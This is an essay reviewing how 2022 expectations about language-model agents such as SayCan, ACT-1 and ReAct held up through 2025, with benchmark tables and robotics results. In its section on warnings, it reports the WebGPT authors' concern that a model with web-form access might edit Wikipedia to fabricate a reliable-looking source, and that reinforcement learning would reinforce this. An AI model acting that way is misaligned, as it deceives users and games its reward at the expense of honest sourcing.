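# How 2022 expectations about language-model agents fared through 2025

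## The three systems of 2022 and what counts as a prediction

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it reaches a goal or stops. In 2022, three systems showed that language models could choose actions as well as write text. SayCan directed a robot in an office kitchen, ACT-1 operated a web browser, and ReAct combined written reasoning with actions such as searching Wikipedia. Their builders and outside observers said how such agents would work, how soon they would be useful, how reliable they would be and what might go wrong. Enough has happened since then to check much of what they said.

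### From language model to agent

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece, given the words so far. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these probabilities: p(w₀) × p(w₁ | w₀) × p(w₂ | w₀, w₁) and so on. To write, the model picks a likely next piece, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), the SayCan paper, pointed out that the model never observes the consequences of its words. Asked for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the room has none.

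There are several ways to make such a model act usefully, and people in 2022 disagreed about which would matter most. Prompting changes only the model's input, which a developer writes as instructions and perhaps a few worked examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. If those examples are recordings of people doing a task, the method is called behavioural cloning, and the model learns to copy what the person did at each point. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, a person or a program scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Unlike behavioural cloning, this doesn't require recordings of the right action.

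*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) combined these training methods in a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web through a text browser and answered questions with references. GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands without training, so the team trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. Imitation is unlikely to take a model far past the people it copies, so the team also collected about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better and trained a reward model to predict these judgements. Reinforcement learning against the reward model helped a little: people preferred the resulting answers to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 58% of the time. Generating 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted score did better, at 68%. Anyone who expected in 2022 that reinforcement learning would make agents succeed must have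 had reasons beyond these results.

An agent needs a loop as well as a trained model, and the loop is run by ordinary software around the model, which engineers call a scaffold. For example, a user might ask an agent to check whether the library is open on Sunday and, if it is, to put a visit in the calendar. The scaffold gives the model the request and a list of permitted actions. The model writes a search in a fixed format (a tool call), and the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then opens the library's page, finds Sunday hours of one to five, and writes a tool call for a calendar entry at two o'clock. The calendar software returns an error because the user has a lunch until three. The model tries half past three instead, the calendar software adds the entry, and the loop ends. Without the loop, a chatbot could have written a fluent paragraph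 about library hours, possibly the wrong ones, but it could not have detected the conflict with the lunch.

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described the same loop formally. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ based on its context, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which is everything it has seen and done so far. Mistakes stay in that context. If each step independently has a 95% chance of going right and the agent never repairs an error, a twenty-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. Much of the argument about agents is over whether they can repair their errors.

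### SayCan, ACT-1 and ReAct

Google researchers released SayCan in April 2022 with Everyday Robots, another division of Google's parent company. A language model rated how useful each of the robot's ready-made skills would be for a request. This rating was combined with a separate estimate of whether the robot could complete the skill from where it was, and the robot carried out the skill with the best combined rating. In August the team replaced the original language model, FLAN, with the larger PaLM. *Google AI integrates PaLM with robotics* (2022), an Alignment Forum post, described the upgrade at the time.

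Adept, a start-up launched that year, announced *ACT-1* on September 14, 2022. ACT-1 was a large model trained to use digital tools, and a Chrome extension let it observe a web page and click, type and scroll on it. In the announcement, Adept showed sped-up videos and promised a technical post, but gave no success rates.

Researchers at Princeton and Google released ReAct in October. They used one to six worked examples to prompt PaLM to write thoughts between its actions. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the context and so affects what the model does next.

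### What people expected, and in what capacity they spoke

Expectations about these systems fall into four kinds. Form is how people would build agents, whether by prompting or by training, and whether with a fixed set of skills or with free use of a screen. Pace is how soon agents would arrive and spread. Reliability covers how often an agent would finish the job, how long the user would wait, and whether the user could tell when something had gone wrong. Risk covers the harm that agents might do and how people would monitor them.

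A forecaster can easily be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. A demonstration video, for instance, is decent evidence about form but almost no evidence about reliability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, made roughly this argument about SayCan in *What's wrong with Google's new robot*. He granted that the demonstration was impressive, but thought a success rate of around 75% was nowhere near good enough for a household robot and advised readers not to expect reliable systems of the kind "in the next several years".

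That is a forecast because its author commits to what will happen and at least roughly when. The Algorithmic Bridge's *ACT-1*, a newsletter article written soon after Adept's announcement, also predicted that in a few years prompting would be as common a way of using computers as smartphones were in 2022. Its author was much more pessimistic about reliability, and saw no obvious way for a written request to convey the context and intention that a human helper would pick up without being told.

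A company's promise can look like a forecast, but the company gains if people believe it. Adept's list of four sweeping changes in how people would use computers began with the words "A few years from now, we believe", and the same page ended with an invitation to apply for a job. The four claims may have been sincere, but they are poor evidence of what a disinterested expert would have predicted in September 2022. Other makers were more modest. Everyday Robots described itself as "a long way from" robots that could turn any instruction into concrete tasks, and Google's *Making robots more helpful with language* called the work early.

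Papers tend to end with research directions, which commit their authors to less than forecasts do. Yao and colleagues wrote that adding multi-task training and reinforcement learning to ReAct "could result in stronger agents". In a blog post that November, *ReAct*, Yao and Cao (2022) presented much the same idea as a plan, with "massive multitask training" and strong reward models. For SayCan, Ichter and Hausman (2022), in *Towards Helpful Robots*, saw a potential future in which robotics could "ride the wave of progress" in language models. Such statements can be scored fairly only if someone tried the idea, and then by whether it worked.

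Warnings are harder to assess, because a good one may lead people to prevent the harm. Nakano and colleagues judged that WebGPT itself posed very little danger, since it could only send search queries and follow links. But they described how a model with access to web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source, and they thought reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it. One should check whether the mechanism was real as well as whether anyone came to harm.

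Some of the best-known statements of 2022 described how existing models performed, without predicting how later ones would. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), first posted that June as *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, tested models on textbook planning problems such as rearranging stacks of blocks. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the group, found GPT-3 "pretty spectacularly bad" at planning in toy domains, as quoted in The Next Web's *Large language models can't plan*. That finding becomes a forecast only if one adds that later models would fail in the same way, a claim that needs its own argument.

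### The scoring rule

Scoring a claim requires knowing who said what and when, what would have counted as right, and what was true at the end of 2025. Evidence from 2026 matters where it strengthens or overturns a verdict, but something that first happened in 2026 does not count as meeting a 2025 deadline.

A prediction's exact wording affects what counts as evidence against it. In September 2022, Lokmat Times' *Most of today's AI will never lead to true human intelligence* (2022) attributed the view in its headline to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, based on an interview with ZDNet. Marcus (2022), in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, noted that the "never" line came from ZDNet's headline and was not a verbatim quotation. LeCun himself said that current approaches were "necessary but not sufficient" and that current models were "missing essential pieces". This fits his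 position paper from that June, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), which proposed a new architecture and new training methods for autonomous agents. A very capable system that combined a language model with other parts would count against the headline but be consistent with the quotation.

Dates need the same care, because authors revise papers. The hope that robotics would improve as language models improved rests on a comparison between PaLM and FLAN, so it dates from August 2022, not from SayCan's first release in April. The current text of *PlanBench* includes results for GPT-4, which OpenAI had not released in June 2022, so those results were added later.

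It is hard to decide what would have counted as right. Adept's boldest claim was that most interaction with computers would be "using natural language, not GUIs" (graphical user interfaces, with their windows, buttons and menus). "Most" ought to mean more than half, and "a few years" from September 2022 reaches the end of 2025 on an ordinary reading, if only just. If a person types one sentence and an agent makes forty clicks in response, the person has used natural language, so the clicks should not count against Adept. But if millions of people delegate an occasional errand and do everything else by hand, the claim is false as written, however impressive the agents are. Marcus's "next several years" might well run past 2025, so a verdict in Marcus's favour at the end of that year is provisional.

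Vague wording can make a claim impossible to prove wrong. The Algorithmic Bridge concluded that ACT-1 had started something people would be discussing for months or years, and it is hard to see how that could have turned out false. Adept expected the delay in "future systems" to become largely imperceptible to humans but didn't name a year. The best remedy is to choose the narrowest reading the wording supports and set the test before looking up the answer. A claim that can't be tested should count as unscorable, because giving it half a point for pointing in the right direction rewards vagueness.

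Selective memory can bias the results before scoring begins, by influencing which claims someone chooses to score. Companies and enthusiasts tend to remember the predictions that came true, while critics tend to remember the ones that failed. Marcus, for example, recalled Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, promising in 2012 that driverless cars would arrive by 2017, and the optimistic coverage in 2015 of Facebook M, a digital assistant that Facebook later cancelled. Both are fair examples, but a list of failures is little help in estimating how often predictions fail. Including every substantive forward-looking claim from a document reduces this bias, so all four of Adept's belong in the table, along with its claim about delay. Some bias remains because SayCan, ACT-1 and ReAct are themselves systems that people still remember.

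| Claim | Source | Date | Kind | Type of statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress in language models will carry over to robots | Ichter and Hausman | August 2022 | Form | Research direction |
| More and sturdier robot skills would ease SayCan's main bottleneck | Ahn and colleagues | April 2022, revised August | Form | Research direction |
| Multi-task training and reinforcement learning could produce stronger agents | Yao and colleagues | October 2022 | Form | Research direction |
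| One model trained on every software tool is a practical path to a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer | Adept | September 2022 | Form | Promise |
| Current approaches are necessary but not sufficient; autonomous agents need a new architecture | LeCun | June and September 2022 | Form | Forecast |
| In a few years, most interaction with computers will be in natural language | Adept | September 2022 | Pace | Promise |
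| In a few years, beginners will be power users without training | Adept | September 2022 | Pace | Promise |
| In a few years, manuals and FAQs will be for models, not people | Adept | September 2022 | Pace | Promise |
| In a few years, AI teammates will speed up breakthroughs in all fields | Adept | September 2022 | Pace | Promise |
| In a few years, prompting will be as common as smartphones | The Algorithmic Bridge | 2022, soon after ACT-1 | Pace | Forecast |
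| Delay will become largely imperceptible (no year given) | Adept | September 2022 | Reliability | Promise |
| No reliable general household robot in the next several years | Marcus | 2022, after SayCan's August update | Reliability | Forecast |
| Written requests will not give agents enough context and intention | The Algorithmic Bridge | 2022, soon after ACT-1 | Reliability | Forecast |
| Language models are poor at producing valid plans | Valmeekam and colleagues | June 2022, later expanded | Reliability | Measurement |
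| People can correct an agent by editing its written reasoning | Yao and Cao | November 2022 | Risk | Research direction |
| Agents with outside access may look up private information or take harmful actions | Yao and colleagues | October 2022 | Risk | Warning |
| The burden of proving web access safe should grow with capability | Nakano and colleagues | December 2021 | Risk | Warning |
| Robots that misunderstand a request could cause major damage | Marcus | 2022, after SayCan's August update | Risk | Warning |
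| Human feedback and staged deployment will guard against harm | Adept | September 2022 | Risk | Promise |

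## SayCan and the expectation that language models would direct robots

The SayCan paper expressed hope that robots would improve as language models improved. It also described the robot's ready-made skills as a limit on the system. These views are in tension, because a better planner does little for a robot that can't open a drawer properly.

### How SayCan chose its next step

The robot starts with a person's instruction, i, and a library of skills. Each skill has a text label, ℓ, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge". The system then works in rounds:

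1. The language model rates every label as a possible next step. The rating, p(ℓ | i), is the probability that the model assigns to the label, given the instruction and the steps taken so far.
2. An affordance function estimates p(c | s, ℓ), the probability that the robot would complete the skill (c) from its current state (s).
3. Software multiplies the two numbers for each skill, and the robot runs the skill with the highest product, p(c | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i).
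4. The software adds that skill's label to the model's input and starts the next round. The loop ends when "done" has the highest product.

Ahn and colleagues multiplied the numbers because they assumed that a skill makes progress only if it succeeds, and then with the probability that the language model gave it. Because the model only rates a fixed list of skills, it can't propose using a vacuum cleaner to a robot that has no vacuuming skill. Google also presented this restriction as a safety feature.

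Here is one round for "I spilled my drink, can you help?", with invented numbers. The sponge is on a counter across the room.

| Skill | Language model's rating | Affordance | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Find a coke can | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

If the robot followed the language model's rating alone, it would close its gripper on empty air. Multiplying that rating by the affordance sends the robot to the sponge first. Once it arrives, the affordance of "pick up the sponge" might rise to 0.80. With a language rating of 0.60, the product would then be 0.48, probably enough for the robot to choose that action next. The real robot's plan was to find a sponge, pick it up and bring it to the person, who still had to do the wiping.

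The team gave the robot the objects' locations in advance, which made "find a sponge" easier than it sounds. Conventional motion-planning software drove the robot to them and put objects down. In the main tests, picking things up was the only movement the robot had learned. The team trained its learned skills by behavioural cloning on 68,000 demonstrations, which operators recorded on ten robots over eleven months, and 12,000 of the robots' own successful attempts. The team trained the affordance function for picking up by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and set the one for putting down to 1.

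SayCan's language model got no extra training, only a prompt with 17 worked examples. In a text-only simulation, SayCan planned 88% of instructions correctly with all the examples and 10% with none. Much of that gap came from the model failing to end its plans with "done". When the team ignored that omission, the model got about half the plans right without examples.

### Results in the kitchen

Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions, using 15 objects and five locations, in a mock kitchen where the robot had trained and in a real office kitchen. Three people judged whether the plan was right and whether the robot completed the task, and two of them had to agree. The researchers tested drawer tasks separately, and compared PaLM with an older language model, FLAN, in the mock kitchen. The last column below divides the execution score by the planning score to give the share of good plans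 that the robot carried out, assuming it never completed a task with a bad plan.

| Test | Right plan | Task achieved | Achieved, given a right plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% | 88% |
| PaLM, real kitchen | 81% | 60% | 74% |
| FLAN, mock kitchen | 70% | 61% | 87% |
| PaLM, drawer tasks | 100% | 33% | 33% |

Moving to a real kitchen barely hurt SayCan's planning but lowered its execution success rate by 14 percentage points. The gap between planning and execution was widest on the drawer tasks. Every plan was correct, and the failures came from the robot not pulling the drawer out far enough to put anything in, or not closing it fully.

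SayCan planned 73% of long requests correctly and completed 47%, in each kitchen. Most failures came from the language model stopping too soon, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects. The system also had no direct way to check whether a skill had worked, so it could drop a can and continue as if still holding it. A follow-up, Inner Monologue, added such checks. Byrne and Tan (2023) wrote in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* that the language model received reports of failure and could plan again.

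Replacing FLAN with PaLM cut SayCan's planning errors by about half, from 30% to 16%, but its execution errors by only a third, from 39% to 26%. Ahn and colleagues wrote that PaLM had halved errors, as did Ichter and Hausman. Google's post for general readers was more precise than these technical accounts, because it claimed half the number of "planning mistakes".

PaLM produced more good plans than FLAN, but the robot carried out good plans at nearly the same rate with both models, 87% with FLAN and 88% with PaLM. If the rates in the table's last column held, a perfect planner would have raised overall success to about 88% in the mock kitchen and 74% in the real one, and any further gain would have had to come from better robot skills.

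Two language models are also too few to show a trend. PaLM and FLAN differed in both size and training data, so we can't tell from comparing them which mattered. Ahn and colleagues did compare three sizes of PaLM without the affordance function. The model with 8 billion weights planned 38% of the instructions correctly, the one with 62 billion planned 72%, and the one with 540 billion planned only 74%. On these tasks, at least, most of the improvement came between 8 billion and 62 billion weights.

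### What the makers expected, and what Marcus objected to

Ichter and Hausman's hope that robotics would benefit from progress in language models therefore had modest support. There was more support for the SayCan paper's other expectation, that more numerous and more robust skills would ease the main bottleneck. Stefanie Tellex, a roboticist at Brown University who was not involved in the project, also thought that widening the range of tasks a robot could perform was still a large unsolved problem.

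Nobody on the project promised a household robot soon. *Google gives its helper robots language skills to understand humans better* (Mc Gowran, 2022) quoted Hausman as saying that the team was "still far from this becoming a household staple". The head of Everyday Robots had been similarly cautious the year before. In *Everyday robots are (slowly) leaving the lab* (Brøndmo, 2021), he imagined robots sorting trash, wiping café tables and tidying chairs, but put helping older people stay independent in "a more distant future". Byrne and Tan expected robots that help with everyday activities "within our lifetimes".

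The first argument in Marcus's August 2022 essay was that a robot might act on a language model's misunderstanding. SayCan's affordance function checked whether an action was feasible, but nothing separately checked whether it was a good idea. If someone says "put it in the dishwasher" and the model takes "it" to mean the cat, a capable robot might well be able to comply. SayCan's formula supports his argument, because the only protection against a feasible but terrible action is a low rating from the language model, which is the part that misunderstood the instruction.

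His second argument was that demonstrations leave out rare situations. Driverless cars had worked well in clear weather in Palo Alto for years but still struggled with snow, and he saw no reason why household robots would avoid the same problem. He also didn't expect more data to solve it, because a home robot can't learn by trial and error at huge scale. Its owner won't tolerate many collisions with the furniture, or even one serious mistake such as putting the cat in the dishwasher.

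His figure of 75% matches the mock kitchen's 74%, though the real kitchen's 60% would have made his case stronger. He was right that the robot had to deal with only six verbs. He also wrote that the system had 0% correct execution on some actions. The many zeros in the main results table belong to comparison systems from which the team had removed the language model. SayCan's worst score in that table was 40%, for requests in the real kitchen that named things indirectly, such as "bring me a fruit". Its one zero for execution came in the drawer tests, where the robot always planned "restock the coke and pepsi into the drawer" correctly but never managed to do it. His claim of 0% execution is defensible if he meant that task, but a reader would probably take it more broadly.

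None of this affects his forecast that reliable household robots were years away, which Hausman would probably have agreed with. They disagreed about whether a language model was a sensible foundation for such a robot.

### From a list of skills to one model

Alphabet closed Everyday Robots during a round of cost-cutting, before the project could show whether SayCan's method worked. *Alphabet's layoffs include robots that cleaned its cafeteria* (Morris, 2023) reported in February that Alphabet had powered down more than 100 of its robots amid 12,000 layoffs. Some of the technology and staff moved to Google Research, according to The Robot Report. Brøndmo, quoted in Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024), later argued that such complex systems needed more patience than venture-funded start-ups had historically had. The closure is evidence about what a company would pay for and for how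 long, but it is weak evidence about the method itself.

Research continued and focused on the bottleneck, physical skills. Byrne and Tan described learning these skills as a "scalable data problem", meaning that a single model trained on enough varied recordings should learn to handle new objects and rooms, much as language models had learned from text. Google's RT-1 learned more than 700 tasks from 130,000 recorded episodes. Unlike text, recordings of robot arms are almost absent from the internet, so people have to make them.

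In 2023 Google also began to merge the planner with the skills. PaLM-E added camera images of the room to the input of the language model that did the planning. RT-2 took a model that already handled images and text and had it output the robot's movements as if they were words. Models like RT-2, called vision-language-action models, turn images and a written instruction directly into movements, without choosing from a list of skills.

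Several of SayCan's authors, among them Hausman, Ichter, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, went on to work at a start-up called Physical Intelligence. Its π0.5 model, released in April 2025, was meant to make robots work in homes where they had not been trained. Black, Brown and colleagues (*π0.5*, 2025) trained it mainly by behavioural cloning. They used about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks, and pictures and text from the web. Marcus had a point about how little data anyone can gather in living rooms, but the team got around part of the problem by using data from other sources.

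At each step, π0.5 first writes down what to do next, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces about a second of movement. In the notation used for SayCan, with o for what the robot observes and a for the movement, the model computes

p(a, ℓ | o, i) = p(a | o, ℓ) × p(ℓ | o, i).

The second factor covers choosing a step and the first covers carrying it out, so the work is still divided as before. But one model now does both jobs, and the step can be any short phrase, not just one from a predefined list. The separate affordance function is also gone. It supplied information about the state of the room to a planner that had no view of it, and the o in the second factor now provides that information directly.

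Black and colleagues then tested whether it mattered who chose the steps by changing the planner while keeping the same movement system. The full π0.5 model did best. A version that did no explicit planning while it ran, but had practised naming steps during training, came second. An expert human choosing the steps did no better than π0.5. GPT-4 did worst as a planner, choosing from a list of common step labels after being given a description of the task.

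The GPT-4 arrangement is close to SayCan without its affordance function, and it came last. GPT-4 was two years old by then and had no robot training, so a newer model might have done better. But even a human expert couldn't get more out of the robot by choosing its steps, so better planning isn't what the robot lacks most, and Ahn and colleagues had been right about the bottleneck.

Robots did benefit from progress in language models, but in a different way from the one SayCan suggested. Developers took a model that had already learned from web text and images and trained it further on robot data. Using a better language model as the planner didn't get them far. When Physical Intelligence left the web data out of the further training, success at moving unfamiliar objects fell from 94% to 74%, so general knowledge clearly helped. Leaving out the recordings of stationary robots in other homes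 reduced success to 31%.

Google did much the same. According to its article *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*, the first Gemini Robotics models were versions of Gemini 2.0 fine-tuned on robot data, with physical action added as an output. But later in 2025, Google brought back a separate planner. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), an "orchestrator" model takes a request, such as packing a suitcase for a trip to London, reasons about it, uses tools, and passes shorter instructions to a second model that moves the robot. The second model can also write out its reasoning before it acts.

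So the split between planner and skills survived, but in a different form from SayCan's. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, lists more than a dozen models built to do the planner's reasoning, but treats their usefulness to a whole robot as still unproven. Another survey, *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026), describes separate planners and all-in-one models as alternatives that researchers are still pursuing. The fixed menu of skills has largely disappeared from the leading systems, as has the idea that a language model could direct a robot well without any training on robot data.

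### What robots could do in homes by 2025 and 2026

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes absent from its training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials per task. Most tasks took two to five minutes. This went well beyond SayCan, which had worked in one real kitchen with known locations. The results also partly addressed Marcus's worry about unfamiliar situations. After training on 104 locations, the model did about as well in new rooms as a version trained on those rooms.

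Physical Intelligence's web post *π0.5* (2025) reported success rates of 83% on full cleaning tasks and 94% on moving named, unfamiliar objects into a drawer. Both figures are averages over the parts of a job, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%. If a robot had an independent 83% chance with each of six dishes, it would clear all six only about a third of the time. The company called the model "far from perfect". It failed to open drawers with unfamiliar handles, its arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it could open and close the same drawer several times.

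Tests by other groups had similar results. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) covered four tasks: cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. Physical Intelligence's earlier model, π0, succeeded about 72% of the time in familiar conditions, and its success rate fell by 13 or 14 points with unfamiliar objects. Two other general models, OpenVLA and RDT-1B, managed about 13% even in familiar conditions. So at the end of 2025, one of the better models did short household tasks at roughly the rate that Marcus had called nowhere near good enough in 2022, although the tasks were much harder and SayCan's robot could not have folded shorts.

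Longer jobs were still difficult in 2026. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) reported that a model called LingBot-VLA-2.0 sorted objects into a refrigerator in 60% of trials and cleaned a stove in 66.7%, both in settings like those it had trained on. It beat π0.5 by two successes on one task and one on the other, but with 15 trials per task, those margins could easily be luck. Its average progress on the refrigerator task was 77%, so here too the robot got through more of the work than the completion rate suggests.

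Performance also varies widely between skills that look alike to a person. In a simulated kitchen, the model in *SLA* (2026) closed a drawer in 97.3% of attempts but moved an object from a cabinet to a counter in only 21.3%. It succeeded in turning the stove on in about half of its attempts and in turning it off in less than a quarter.

Robots have improved at particular chores. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence released a version of its model that used reinforcement learning to become faster and more reliable at real tasks. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company's later π0.7 matched those specialised models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. π0.7 also folded T-shirts on an industrial two-armed robot with an 80% success rate, although the company had collected no folding data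 on that machine. Such results make a useful home robot much easier to imagine than it was in 2022, but they come from the developer's own tests of chosen tasks, and a robot in a home would also have to cope with unpredictable clutter.

The products were further behind. The best known is NEO, a humanoid robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X. In 2025 it could handle only large things such as a vacuum cleaner, according to *这个机器人的手，有点灵活过头了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. By July 2026 the company was showing videos of new hands that could screw in a light bulb, assemble Lego and pick grapes. That month, Mielnik wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) that NEO would reach American homes at the end of the year, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and that remote operators would control it at first because it couldn't yet work fully on its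 own.

In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as already on sale but still controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. The robot has impressive hands, but for now a stranger operating it can see into the buyer's kitchen. Marcus's forecast was correct at the end of 2025, and four years after he made it there was still no general household robot that an owner could rely on to do the chores unaided. His explanation has held up less well. Robots built on language models still misjudge what to do next, but much of their difficulty in cleaning a kitchen comes from handling cabinets, drawers and dishes.

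## ReAct and the expectation that written reasoning would make models act well

SayCan's language model could rate possible next steps, but it had no way to write out why the last one had gone wrong. ReAct let a model write this kind of reasoning between actions and use it in later steps.

Researchers already knew that language models did better on arithmetic and common-sense questions if they wrote out their reasoning first, a technique called chain of thought. But a model that only reasons can't look anything up, so a fact it invents early on may carry through to its answer. Agents like SayCan got information from the world but wrote no reasoning. Yao and colleagues expected each ability to help the other.

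### Thoughts as a kind of action

Call the set of things an agent can do A. In a household game, A includes "go to cabinet 1", and in a question-answering task it includes searching Wikipedia. ReAct enlarges this set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is every possible piece of text. An action from A brings back an observation, while a thought, which is a piece of text from L, only lengthens the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ).

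Here is a shortened trace, adapted from a worked example in ReAct's prompts. The task is to put a spray bottle on the toilet.

| Type | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Thought | I need to find a spray bottle, then put it on the toilet. Cabinets are a likely place, so I'll start with cabinet 1. |
| Action | Go to cabinet 1 |
| Observation | A cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle |
| Action | Go to cabinet 2 |
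| Observation | A spray bottle |
| Thought | I've found the spray bottle. Next I need to take it. |
| Action | Take the spray bottle from cabinet 2 |

The first thought splits the goal into parts and adds a guess about where people keep spray bottles. The later one records that one part is finished. Without such notes, the model often lost track of what it had already done.

There are infinitely many thoughts an agent could write, so one that started from nothing would be unlikely to learn which are worth writing. ReAct relied on PaLM having already learned from a large amount of human writing. To make the worked examples, people did a few tasks and typed their thoughts as they went. The model wrote a thought before every action when answering questions, but in longer tasks it chose when to write one.

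### What ReAct achieved in 2022

The team tried ReAct on four tests. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house. WebShop is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy one that fits a description, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, and Fever has claims to check against Wikipedia. The numbers are percentages of tasks done correctly.

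| Test | Actions only | Reasoning only | ReAct | Trained system, for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld, best prompt | 45 | – | 71 | 37 |
| WebShop | 30.1 | – | 40.0 | 29.1 |
| HotpotQA | 25.7 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 67.5 |
| Fever | 58.9 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 89.5 |

The 71% on ALFWorld is the score of the best of six prompts, which differed only in the choice and order of their worked examples. The six averaged 57% and the worst scored 48%, so 71% is a flattering figure. But even the worst ReAct prompt beat the best action-only prompt, so the thoughts did help in this experiment. The trained system in that row, BUTLER, had learned from about 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task. Yao and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that another group had done much better than BUTLER by fine-tuning the small model GPT-2, but they left that result out because its training had mixed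 all the task types.

ReAct also tested whether the content of the thoughts mattered. Prompts in the style of Inner Monologue, the follow-up to SayCan, limited the model's thoughts to what it could see and what it still had to do. The best of these prompts scored 53%. With these prompts, the model often misjudged when it had finished part of a task and had trouble working out where an object was likely to be.

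On WebShop, expert humans managed 59.6%, well above ReAct's 40%. They looked at more products and reworded their searches more often.

ReAct did slightly worse on HotpotQA than reasoning without tools, partly because its search tool was deliberately weak. The tool returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or the next sentence containing a given phrase. A combined method did better than either. If ReAct hadn't answered within seven steps, the model reasoned through the question 21 times without tools and gave the most common answer. This raised the score to 35.1%, about half that of the best specially trained system.

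The researchers read 50 of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA and 50 from reasoning alone. Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, including a pattern specific to ReAct in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that found nothing useful, and most of the rest were correct answers in the wrong wording. In this sample, looking things up eliminated failures from invented facts, which made up 56% of failures when the model reasoned without tools, but the model was much more likely to get stuck. The researchers suspected that it stayed in the loop because it always chose the most likely next piece of text.

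### What the authors expected next

Yao and colleagues thought that limits on input length would restrict prompting. A complicated task with many possible actions needs many demonstrations, and these would soon exceed what a model could accept.

"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" expected fine-tuning to work better than prompting and gave some evidence for it. The researchers fine-tuned two smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 traces in which ReAct had reached the right answer on HotpotQA. ReAct had been the worst of four methods when these models were only prompted, but it was the best of the four after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights beat every prompted model with 62 billion, and the fine-tuned one with 62 billion beat every prompted model with 540 billion. The researchers believed that more human-written examples would improve the results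 further.

ReAct had much less evidence for its suggestion that reinforcement learning could produce stronger agents. On WebShop, a system trained by imitation had succeeded 29.1% of the time, and one with reinforcement learning added had succeeded 28.7%. WebGPT had gained only a little from reinforcement learning. Because the suggestion went beyond the paper's own evidence, it deserves more credit for turning out right than a safe extrapolation would.

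The shortage of room in the prompt eased quickly. In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced a version of GPT-3.5 that accepted about 20 pages of text, four times as much as before. But room was probably never the main obstacle on HotpotQA, because *ReAct* had reported that using more than six worked examples didn't help.

### The 2024 critique

ReAct's format became the basis for many other agents, including AutoGPT. Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group had reported GPT-3's failures at planning in 2022, doubted that ReAct worked because of its written reasoning. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, returned to ALFWorld with newer models and changed only the worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of tasks the models solved after some of these changes.

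| Change to the worked examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (standard ReAct) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Thoughts replaced by uninformative text | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Two failed actions added, with no advice on what to do next | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
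| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct's success depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, rather than on the content of the thoughts or their placement between actions. The original prompts always used two examples of the same type as the test, so a model could succeed by copying their pattern and swapping in new objects.

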